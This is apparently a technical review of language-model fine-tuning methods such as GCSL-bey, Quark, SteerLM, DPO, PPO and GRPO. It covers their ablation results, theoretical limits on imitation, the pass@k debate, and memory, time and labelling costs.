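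GCSL-bey differs from SFT in several ways at once, and Li and colleagues tested some of them separately with the Qwen model.

| Variant | Average maximum toxicity | Code pass rate | Beyond Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated responses without goals | 0.132 | 0.727 | 0.598 |
| GCSL-bey | 0.125 | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| GCSL-bey-NL, no explanation of the scale | 0.119 | 0.772 | 0.703 |
| GCSL-bey-NL | 0.115 | 0.777 | 0.714 |
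| GCSL-bey, no filter | 0.173 | 0.694 | 0.634 |
| GCSL-bey-NL, no filter | 0.156 | 0.743 | 0.658 |
| Classic GCSL, exact scores instead of bins | 0.179 | 0.614 | 0.485 |
| Classic GCSL in words, exact scores instead of bins | 0.168 | 0.630 | 0.506 |

The first row is the control that copies the better responses but leaves out the goals. On code, copying alone added 0.035 to SFT's Beyond Score, labelling the copies with goal tokens added another 0.078, and replacing the tokens with words added 0.038. About half of the total improvement therefore came from adding the goal tokens. On toxicity, the same three changes added only 0.007, 0.007 and 0.010.

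Most of the benefit of using words remained when the instruction no longer explained the scale. But these comparisons can't show how much of that benefit comes from understanding the threshold, because an instruction to write correct, efficient Python might improve the code even without a number.

GCSL-bey needs the filter. Without it, GCSL-bey did worse than classic GCSL on both tasks and worse than SFT on toxicity, so thresholds alone didn't produce the gains. One likely reason is that records with other goals dilute the training data. In the example with 100 responses, the goal that the user will request accounts for 20 of 300 records before the filter and 20 of 60 after it. Classic GCSL had no such filter, so comparing it with GCSL-bey tests thresholds and filtering together. A fairer test of thresholds would also remove the lower bins from classic GCSL. The later version of the paper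 reports that removing only the worst goals is enough for good results, which makes the exact position of the cutoff less important.

It was also necessary to group scores into bins. If exact scores are used as goals, each score appears in only a few examples, so the policy has little data for learning what it means. Adding more bins helped until the top bin had too few examples.

### Attributes and written feedback

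SteerLM applies the same idea to several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and humour. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes a dataset for this method, developers first train a model on human ratings to predict these attributes. They use it to label a dataset and then fine-tune a language model to write responses with stated attribute values.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) explains that SteerLM's main training uses existing datasets and that a round of training on the model's own responses is optional. Li and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe SteerLM as needing a reward model for online updates. Its attribute predictor is a learned scorer, but developers need it only before the main training.

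SteerLM's training doesn't check whether the finished model's responses have the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version that does. It samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and uses a KL loss to move the policy towards those that a reward model rates as having the right attributes. This improves control but requires a scorer for new responses. SteerLM is still a common baseline. For example, *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a new method with a model fine-tuned on lists of attributes and levels.

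Luo and colleagues replace the score with written feedback, such as "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose". Two responses may deserve the same score for different reasons, and written feedback preserves those reasons. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to write a response given the prompt and the feedback it received. In an optional online stage, which works much like Quark, the policy writes responses conditioned on positive feedback, a model comments on them, and the policy trains on the responses with their new comments.

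They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with comments from GPT-5-nano. In the table, RFT is filtered SFT on the policy's correct answers. The figures are average percent accuracy on five math tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT, offline | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
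| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, then online stage | 38.7 | 47.8 |

In offline training, conditioning on all the feedback was slightly worse than filtering. The large gain came from the online stage, as it did in Quark. Luo and colleagues had to check answers to prepare the offline data, although they say their method needs no verifier. They dropped problems where all eight answers were correct or all were wrong, then picked one correct and one wrong answer to each remaining problem.

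The online stage also became unstable when the positive feedback praised brevity. Short responses received comments that they were concise, and training on those comments made the next responses even shorter. Removing feedback about length solved the problem. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

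Li and colleagues proposed GCSL-bey and tested it only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so Luo and colleagues' offline result is a useful check on their experiments. In both studies, conditioning on all the data, good and bad, did not consistently beat filtered SFT. GCSL-bey did beat it, but only after discarding the lower goals. The evidence justifies trying GCSL-bey-NL on a dataset with graded scores, especially if filtering would leave few examples. It doesn't show that the gains would be as large with a bigger model, full fine-tuning or another group's implementation of the baselines.

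### Can users request bad responses?

A policy that has learned what low-scoring responses look like can produce them on request. Luo and colleagues measured this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Their offline model got 68.5% right when given feedback that described a clear and correct solution, but only 17.1% when the feedback described an incoherent one. The original model got 63.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training, scored between 76% and 78% whatever feedback it was told to expect.

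This matters little for mathematics, but for toxicity it means that conditioning the model on the lowest-score token produces toxic text. Lu and colleagues point out that developers can erase the parameters for the low-score tokens before releasing a Quark model. They expect this to reduce bad behaviour without fully preventing it, since the rest of the network still contains what it learned from the low-scoring examples. Quark's own training also weakens the token's effect somewhat, because even the worst bin becomes less toxic as the pool fills with better responses.

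Developers can't erase goals written in words this way. If a model was trained with classic GCSL on instructions such as "a non-toxicity score between 0 and 0.2", any user can type one. Threshold goals are safer, because a user who types "at least 0" allows a toxic response but doesn't request one. The filter also keeps the worst responses out of GCSL-bey's training data, so the policy never learns to imitate them.

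## Is a model limited to the average quality of the data it imitates?

A model that imitated its training data perfectly would match the average quality of that data on the training prompts. Real models never fit that closely, and on new prompts they can do better or worse than their examples. The last column of the six-column table marks SFT, classic GCSL and Quark as subject to this "bounded learning constraint" and the other methods as free of it. This column is the least reliable because the argument behind it applies equally to GCSL-bey and classic GCSL, Quark can raise its own average by renewing its data, and DPO, PPO and GRPO have a different kind of limit.

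### Why does imitation pull towards the average?

Suppose the selected data contain two responses to a prompt equally often, one scoring 1.0 and the other 0.7. The average SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its own responses score 0.85 on average. A model that wrote the better response 90% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time would average 0.97, but its loss would be 1.20 instead of 0.69, so training would push its average score back towards 0.85.

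The later version of the paper by Li and colleagues puts this in general form. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of each response among the selected examples for a prompt. The average loss is then

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the data's exactly, and the model's average score then equals the data's average score.

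For a fit that is close but not perfect, they use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that converts a KL divergence into a limit on how far two averages can differ:

$$|J - \bar r| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

Here $J$ is the model's average score on the training prompts, $\bar r$ is the data's average score, and $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $J$ and $\bar r$ differ by at most 0.1.

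Few models fit their data this well. In the toxicity experiment, each training prompt had only one response, so the divergence is the negative log-probability of that response. A divergence of 0.02 means the model reproduces the response about 98% of the time. At a divergence of 2, the probability is about 14%, and the inequality allows any average from 0 to 1. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has an overall probability below one in a billion. The inequality therefore constrains only models that have almost memorised their data. For other models, the argument gives the direction in which training pushes them but doesn't set a limit.

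How the model generates text also matters. Suppose 75% of the answers to a question in the data are correct, and the rest are wrong in many different ways. A perfect imitator that samples at random is right 75% of the time, but one that always gives its most likely answer is right every time. Li and colleagues used nucleus sampling in their toxicity test, which leaves out the least likely tokens, so even a perfect imitator's output might have differed from the data's average toxicity.

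### Do threshold goals escape the average?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same analysis applies to GCSL-bey at any fixed threshold. Its highest goal has the same examples as classic GCSL's top bin, so a perfect fit would reproduce the same average. They argue for GCSL-bey on the grounds that the model generalises, applying what it learns from several thresholds to new prompts. They compare this with few-shot prompting, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples. Few-shot prompting shows that models can generalise from a few examples, but not that they can exceed the quality of those examples.

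The researchers tested this by asking a trained GCSL-bey-NL model for scores 1.04 to 1.24 times the highest threshold in its training. For a threshold of 0.80, a factor of 1.04 gives a target of 0.83. As the factor increased, performance improved slightly and then declined. The improvement suggests that the model can use the number in its instructions to produce slightly better outputs. But the effect is small, and some of the requested scores may have been impossible. The paper's example goal for code is a score above 0.82, and 1.24 times that is 1.02 on a scale that ends at 1.

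None of the experiments directly tests for this limit by comparing the model's average score with that of its top examples on the same prompts. The code results suggest that the limit may not have mattered, because the model fell short of its examples mainly by failing to solve new problems. All the training examples for the goal "above 0.82" score more than 0.82, while GCSL-bey-NL averaged 0.714 on the test problems. Most of the shortfall comes from failed programs, which score zero.

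The "Yes" for GCSL-bey in the last column is therefore a claim about how well it generalises. The better test scores make that claim plausible, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

### When does asking for a high score work?

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analysed the general technique of training a model on actions labelled with their results and then requesting a good result. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, this technique works reliably only if the requested score occurs in the data, the user knows which score to request, and luck plays little part in the results.

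For a task of $H$ steps with a reward of 0 to 1 at each step, they show that

$$\text{requested score} - \text{achieved score} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action has something other than its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the probability that the data-generating policy gets the requested score. A language model's response can count as a single step, so $H = 1$. If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves what the user requests. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and one response in ten has the requested score, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only one in a hundred has it, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing. Requesting a rarer score makes luck a bigger problem.

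In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a policy asked for success chooses each one half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is better than the data's overall success rate of 18%, but the examples it imitates are all successes, with an average score of 1. The argument in the previous section assumes that each response has a fixed quality. When scores depend partly on luck, as customers' ratings do, even a perfect imitator can fall well below the average of its selected examples.

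Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best attempts in the data limit the technique. This is compatible with a pull towards the average, because narrowing the top bin moves its average closer to the best score in the data, though it also leaves fewer examples. In one of their constructed tasks, the number of attempts needed before the policy preferred the better first action grew with the number of steps $H$ as $10^{H/2}$, which is ten billion for 20 steps.

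The technique also can't reliably combine the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one solution sets up an equation correctly then makes an arithmetic mistake, while another starts from the wrong equation but calculates carefully. Both get zero, so neither is an example of how to succeed. A method that learns the value of intermediate steps could learn that the first solution started well. In experiments on simulated robots, such methods usually beat both filtered imitation and conditioning on scores, most clearly in mazes where the agent had to join pieces of different routes. Conditioning on scores did well with 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, which were good but not perfect.

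### Quark renews its own data

The table lists Quark as bounded by the average quality of its data because each training step imitates the responses in a bin. But the average quality of the top bin can rise every round as the policy adds better responses to the pool. Quark is therefore a form of expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly generates attempts, keeps or favours the best ones and imitates them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes STaR, another expert iteration method, as a forerunner of today's reinforcement learning for reasoning.

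A simplified version shows how much repetition can achieve. Suppose a model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed, and in each round it perfectly imitates the best fifth of its latest responses.

| Rounds | Share of the original model's responses that remain | Average score, in standard deviations above the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best 20% | 1.40 |
| 2 | Best 4% | 2.15 |
| 3 | Best 0.8% | 2.74 |

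The model's average keeps rising, even though in every round it only matches the average of its examples. However, it only writes the original model's rare good responses more often, and never writes anything the original couldn't have written. To go beyond those responses, it has to generalise from one prompt to another or combine what it has learned in new ways.

Lu and colleagues found that sampling more often made Quark's text less toxic and more varied, even when the number of training steps stayed the same. So the "No" for Quark is accurate for a single round but misleading for the whole method. The same is true of SFT when a developer repeats the filtering on new responses.

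### What can a fixed set of pairs teach?

DPO doesn't train a model to match the average of its preferred responses, and in the experiment with bold headings the model went far beyond them. Whether this improves the model depends on the quality of responses that may not be in the data.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study this using the idea of coverage. In their analysis, the reference model writes the pairs. It covers a policy if no response is more than $C$ times as likely under that policy as under the reference model:

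$$\max_{x,y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

DPO provably needs global coverage, meaning that no possible policy gives any response more than $C$ times the probability the reference model gives it, for some constant $C$. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Online reinforcement learning needs this limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

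The proof uses three responses, and the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose it gives each of these a probability of 0.5, both have a true score of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If DPO's implicit reward for both is −0.01 instead of 0, their probabilities fall to 0.452 each. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. Because the reference model never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the policy is almost exactly right on everything in the data.

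An online method with a KL penalty measures the divergence on the policy's own responses, so it notices when the policy starts to write the third one. The best policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The penalty therefore can't exceed the gain in score. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

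The theorem shows only that DPO can fail without global coverage. A language model shares parameters between responses, so it can also extrapolate correctly. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features lie along a line. Suppose the data contain only the first two responses, the second is better than the first, and the third is best. All three start with a probability of 0.33. If training moves the policy along the line, the probabilities might become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The policy has improved even though both responses in the data have become less likely. If the third response were worse than the other two, the same training would have made the policy worse.

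The researchers' remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy, which need no scores or labels. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work.

Training in rounds, with new pairs each time, addresses the problem more directly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to have enough coverage for the strongest models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that training in rounds improves coverage if the batches are large enough, so the limit comes from the fixed pairs rather than from DPO's loss.

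### What limits PPO and GRPO?

PPO and GRPO have no dataset of responses to imitate, so they have no average to match. Their limits come from the KL penalty and from what the policy happens to generate. With a pass/fail score, let $p$ be the reference model's chance of solving a problem. The best policy for the KL-penalised objective then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

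The table compares this with the chance that a group of eight responses from the reference model contains a correct one.

| Reference model's success rate | Best policy's success rate, β = 0.1 | Groups of eight with a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18.1% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.0008% |

If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the penalty would allow the policy to solve it almost every time, but training rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce. Removing the penalty doesn't change this. The policy can still learn to solve the problem if training on easier ones makes it more likely to answer this one correctly. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

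### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. It uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large $k$ shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

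The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The models came from two families, and tests on code and on problems with images supported the same conclusion.

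The curves can cross like this when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@128 drops to 50%.

A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and more attempts make lucky guesses more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions with correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base models. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

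Distillation, a form of imitation in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, extended what models could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. This is the opposite of what the table's last column suggests, since it marks imitation as bounded. The quality of the data does limit an imitator, but the data can be much better than the model's own output.

Later studies dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it already had. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a base model with ProRL, a version trained with reinforcement learning for unusually long. On one graph-colouring task, the base model succeeded in 14% of single attempts but solved every problem within 64 attempts, so training had mainly made success more reliable. On a harder version, the base model solved nothing with one or two attempts, while ProRL solved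 88.1% with one and 98.0% with two. The paper reports that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks and shrank it on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The researchers also trained separate models on problems grouped by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. The loss of range may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

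*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly treats a crossover as evidence of how training moves success from some prompts to others, not of an absolute ceiling. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, finding that training changed which outputs a model produced but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding is narrower than a limit on which problems a model can solve.

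### A controlled comparison of GRPO and imitation

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace one letter with a string of letters, or that string with the letter. The model trained on chains of single replacements, and then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. The verifier checked the format and the final letter, but not whether each step was valid.

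On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time was too long to fit. The table shows how many of these problems the pretrained model solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Difficulty | Extra steps beyond the limit | Solved by the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, an imitation method that works like RAFT. Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO kept improving and learned to solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It solved them by merging several rules into one valid step, and the pretraining data contained no such steps.

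The methods are similar early on because, with pass/fail scores and unlimited samples, the first update of rejection fine-tuning points in the same direction as the policy gradient. They diverge because imitation copies everything in a correct answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in one of the correct answers and both wrong ones. Imitation makes the step more likely. GRPO's update depends on the step's frequency in correct answers minus its frequency in wrong ones, here 0.5 − 1, so GRPO makes the step less likely. In the experiment, the model trained by imitation produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. This suggests that training on wrong answers does more than keep the policy's responses varied, the benefit that Xiong and colleagues emphasised.

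Pretraining also affected what the model could learn. GRPO reliably found the merged steps only if the pretraining data had contained runs of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the GRPO part of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. Supervised training first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long for this approach, with 40 circuits per level. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The GRPO-trained model also applied one simplification that it had never needed in training to 7 of 9 suitable circuits, but it did not apply another, which has a different structure, to any of the 11 circuits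 that suited it.

These results show that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model almost never produces, and in the artificial language it did this better than repeated imitation. But the hard problems were out of reach mainly because of the token limit. The starting models already knew the individual steps, so the experiments don't show that GRPO can give a model knowledge it lacks.

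## What do the requirements cost in memory, time and labels?

The requirements in the six-column table differ greatly in how much memory, time and labelling they take. If the models are all the same size, a frozen reference model adds an eighth to the memory SFT needs, while a trained value model doubles it. Online training takes longer because the policy has to keep generating new responses. Human judgements can cost more than all the computing, at least when the model is small.

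### Adding up the memory

Training a parameter takes far more memory than storing it. In a common set-up, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB to store.

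The figures in the table apply when all the models are this size. They don't include activations (the intermediate results that training stores to calculate gradients) or the caches that models use when generating text.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, or GCSL without a KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO, or GRPO with a verifier | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
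| GRPO or Quark with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |

Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, lists about 14 GB for each of PPO's four models, or 56 GB in total, for the weights alone. Training a model takes eight times as much memory as storing it, so SFT, which trains one model, needs 112 GB. PPO adds two frozen models, which take 28 GB together, and a value model, which is also trained and takes another 112 GB. The total is 252 GB, or 2.25 times as much as SFT, although PPO uses four times as many models.

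Replacing the reward model with a verifier saves 14 GB. If the developer also drops the reference model, GRPO needs 112 GB, the same as SFT. These figures assume the models are all the same size. A frozen reward model with 70 billion parameters would take 140 GB, more than it takes to train the 7-billion-parameter policy.

### Reducing the total

LoRA greatly reduces the number of trained parameters. If it adds weights equal to 1% of the model's original parameters, SFT needs about 15 GB, and PPO with four separate models needs about 58 GB. The memory ratio is then roughly four to one, matching the number of models, because nearly all the parameters are frozen.

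LoRA also allows models to share their frozen weights. The policy turns back into the reference model when its added weights are switched off, and the value model can have its own added weights on the same base. PPO then needs about 30 GB of memory, nearly half of it for the reward model.

The value model can also share the policy network's layers without LoRA. Lambert mentions implementations that attach the value model's output layer to the policy network. This removes nearly all of the value model's 112 GB, but the shared layers must then be trained on two objectives.

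For DPO, a program can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training and then unload the model, which reduces total memory from 126 to 112 GB. It saves only one number per response, so 100,000 pairs take less than a megabyte. PPO and GRPO can't do this because they generate their responses during training. In the loop Lambert describes, a program computes these log-probabilities once for each batch of new responses and stores them. It can unload the reference model from the GPU during the updates, but has to reload it for the next batch.

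Precomputing the reference model's probabilities is impractical for Quark because its KL penalty uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. With 100,000 possible tokens and 2 bytes per probability, a 200-token response would take 40 MB, and the 85,000 responses in a toxicity dataset would take 3.4 TB.

Offloading keeps data in the computer's ordinary memory until the GPU needs it. Of the 112 GB for training a model, 84 GB holds the precise copies of the weights and Adam's averages, which the GPU uses only when it updates the weights. Moving them back and forth takes time.

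### Measured memory

*Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured SFT with a 7-billion-parameter model on 80 GB GPUs. Peak memory was between 57.7 and 63.5 GB per GPU, depending on the dataset, which is about half what the sum predicts. This is probably because the training used lower precision. If the weights, gradients and Adam's averages all use 2-byte numbers and no higher-precision copy of the weights is kept, each trained parameter needs 8 bytes and the model needs 56 GB. Lower precision can therefore save four times as much memory as removing a reference model of the same size.

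GRPO's update phase reached 75.4 GB with the same model, even without a reference model. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model, needed only 62.6 GB. Differences in activations can evidently affect memory use more than differences in parameter count.

Activations are also why LoRA may save less memory than the sum suggests. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LoRA reached 68.4 GB, while full fine-tuning reached 58.7 GB with gradient checkpointing, which discards activations and recalculates them later. The LoRA run was 52% faster, so it probably didn't use checkpointing. In a separate test on one GPU, checkpointing reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's peak memory from 61.8 to 25.6 GB and made training 19% slower.

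Developers can also divide the data structures used in training among several GPUs. ZeRO-3, the most thorough version that Shi and colleagues tested, reduced peak memory to 25.2 GB on each of eight GPUs. Dividing 112 GB equally would put 14 GB on each GPU, and activations and temporary copies probably account for much of the other 11.2 GB. Shi and colleagues didn't measure PPO, so their results don't test the 252 GB estimate.

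*DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with and without LoRA on four GPUs, using checkpointing and offloading for both versions. The table also includes the paper's own method, DART-ES. Memory is in GiB, which are about 7% larger than GB.

| Model | GRPO, memory per GPU | GRPO with LoRA, memory | DART-ES, memory | GRPO, seconds per step | GRPO with LoRA, seconds | DART-ES, seconds |
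|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.7 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 77 | 147 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 151 | 252 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 | 296 | 419 | 173 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 110 | 161 | 93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 278 | 667 | 235 |

LoRA reduced peak memory by 14–36%, much less than the sum predicts. One reason is that offloading had already moved much of what LoRA eliminates out of GPU memory. The GPUs also had to hold a copy of the policy for generating responses, which the sum leaves out. Steps took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long with LoRA. Since LoRA was fast in Shi and colleagues' SFT test, the slowdown may come from this software set-up.

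DART-ES avoids the 16 bytes because it calculates no gradients. It makes many copies of the policy with random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. With Qwen2.5 3B, each step tested 60 altered copies on 256 problems, which required 15,360 scored answers, compared with 2,048 for GRPO. Both methods reached 87.3% on school mathematics problems. DART-ES therefore saves memory but needs more scores, which is a good trade when a program can mark the answers but a poor one when people have to.

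### How long did PPO and Quark take?

Li and colleagues compared training times on a single H100 GPU. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, using the largest batch that fit in memory for each method. They measured time "from the start until convergence".

| Method | Toxicity: hours | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic response | Code: hours | Pass rate | Beyond Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
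| PPO | 12.9 | 0.102 | 1.3% | 24.5 | 0.826 | 0.719 |
| Quark | 11.1 | 0.107 | 1.5% | 20.8 | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| SFT | 7.6 | 0.139 | 3.2% | 11.6 | 0.723 | 0.563 |
| GCSL-bey-NL | 8.1 | 0.115 | 1.9% | 12.4 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

PPO took 1.6 times as long as GCSL-bey-NL on toxicity and twice as long on code. It did better on every measure, although its lead in the Beyond Score is smaller than the variation between runs. On code, it solved about 5 more problems in 100. Li and colleagues suggest that the code dataset favors offline methods because its example solutions range from slow to very fast. With less varied data, the online methods might have a larger lead.

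Quark took about 15% less time than PPO and performed about as well. Quark has no value model, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the time saved to that alone. A value model can also save time by reducing the number of responses needed. GCSL-bey-NL took only about 7% longer than SFT.

These figures are hard to generalise because Li and colleagues trained each model until it converged. SFT on code took 11.6 hours, although it used only the best 5,000 of 20,000 programs. Shi and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples in 11.6 GPU-hours, on older GPUs. Li and colleagues' runs therefore probably went through the data many times, and a different definition of convergence could change the ratios between the methods.

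### Do the offline times include preparing the data?

Li and colleagues don't say whether "the start" comes before or after they prepared the offline data. This matters for toxicity, where the base model had to generate 85,000 responses and Perspective API had to score them.

If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the GPU generated 5,000 tokens a second, and the API accepted ten requests a second, generation would take 28 minutes and scoring 2.4 hours. If the published time excludes this work, GCSL-bey-NL's total would rise from 8.1 to about 10.9 hours, almost the same as Quark's. DPO needed five responses to each prompt, so scoring them at the same rate would take nearly 12 hours.

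However, a developer has to generate and score the responses only once, because SFT, GCSL-bey-NL and any repeated runs can all use the same ones. PPO and Quark have to generate and score new responses in every run. This work is also less of a concern for code, because the dataset already contained the programs and information about their speed.

### Why does generation take so long?

Generation is slow because the GPU has to read all the model's weights again for each new token. A GPU that reads 3.5 terabytes a second takes 4 milliseconds to read the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-token response takes at least 4 seconds. During training, the response already exists, so the GPU can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but it uses the GPU much more efficiently.

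Generating many responses together takes less time per response because they share each read of the model's weights. But if training waits for the whole batch, the longest response determines how long generation takes. The other models in PPO add less time because they process finished responses instead of generating their own.

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that generation accounts for more than 70% of training time, and its own experiments support the idea that generation takes the most time. GRPO normally makes one update from each batch of responses. The paper's method, SFPO, makes several, moves the weights part of the way back to where they started, and then makes one more.

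| Model | Reduction in responses needed to match GRPO's best accuracy | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 3.21 times | 2.62 times |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 3.50 times | 2.65 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 4.93 times | 4.19 times |

Dividing one reduction by the other shows that SFPO spent only 18–32% more time on each batch, despite the extra updates. So updating the policy must have taken little time compared with the rest of the work. The exact share of time spent on updates is uncertain, because SFPO switches to ordinary GRPO when the policy's outputs start to change sharply.

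PPO can also train on each batch of responses more than once. Lambert gives two to six passes as typical, and warns that with more passes the policy moves too far from the version that generated the responses. Clipping makes moderate reuse safer, but old responses are still less informative than new ones.

### What do sandboxes add?

When the policy writes code, training also requires running that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents a faulty or harmful program from affecting the rest of the system. If a batch contains 2,048 programs, each takes 2 seconds to test, and the sandbox runs 16 at once, testing takes 256 seconds. Adding this to each step would nearly double the 296 seconds that GRPO took per step with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

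Measuring speed as well as correctness makes the problem worse. Programs that run on the same processor slow each other down, so running more of them at once makes the timings less reliable.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the extra time that online training takes on code to the sandbox. PPO took 12.1 hours longer than GCSL-bey-NL on code, but only 4.8 hours longer on toxicity. However, they didn't time the sandbox separately. Offline training also took longer on code, so some of the difference probably comes from the task itself, such as longer responses.

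### How many judgements does each method need?

The price of a judgement depends on who makes it and how much expertise it requires, so it helps to count judgements first. The last column of the table converts the counts into hours, assuming a person spends 30 seconds on each score.

| Training run | Source of scores | Number of scores | Hours for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSL-bey, recommendations | Customers | 4,096 | 34 |
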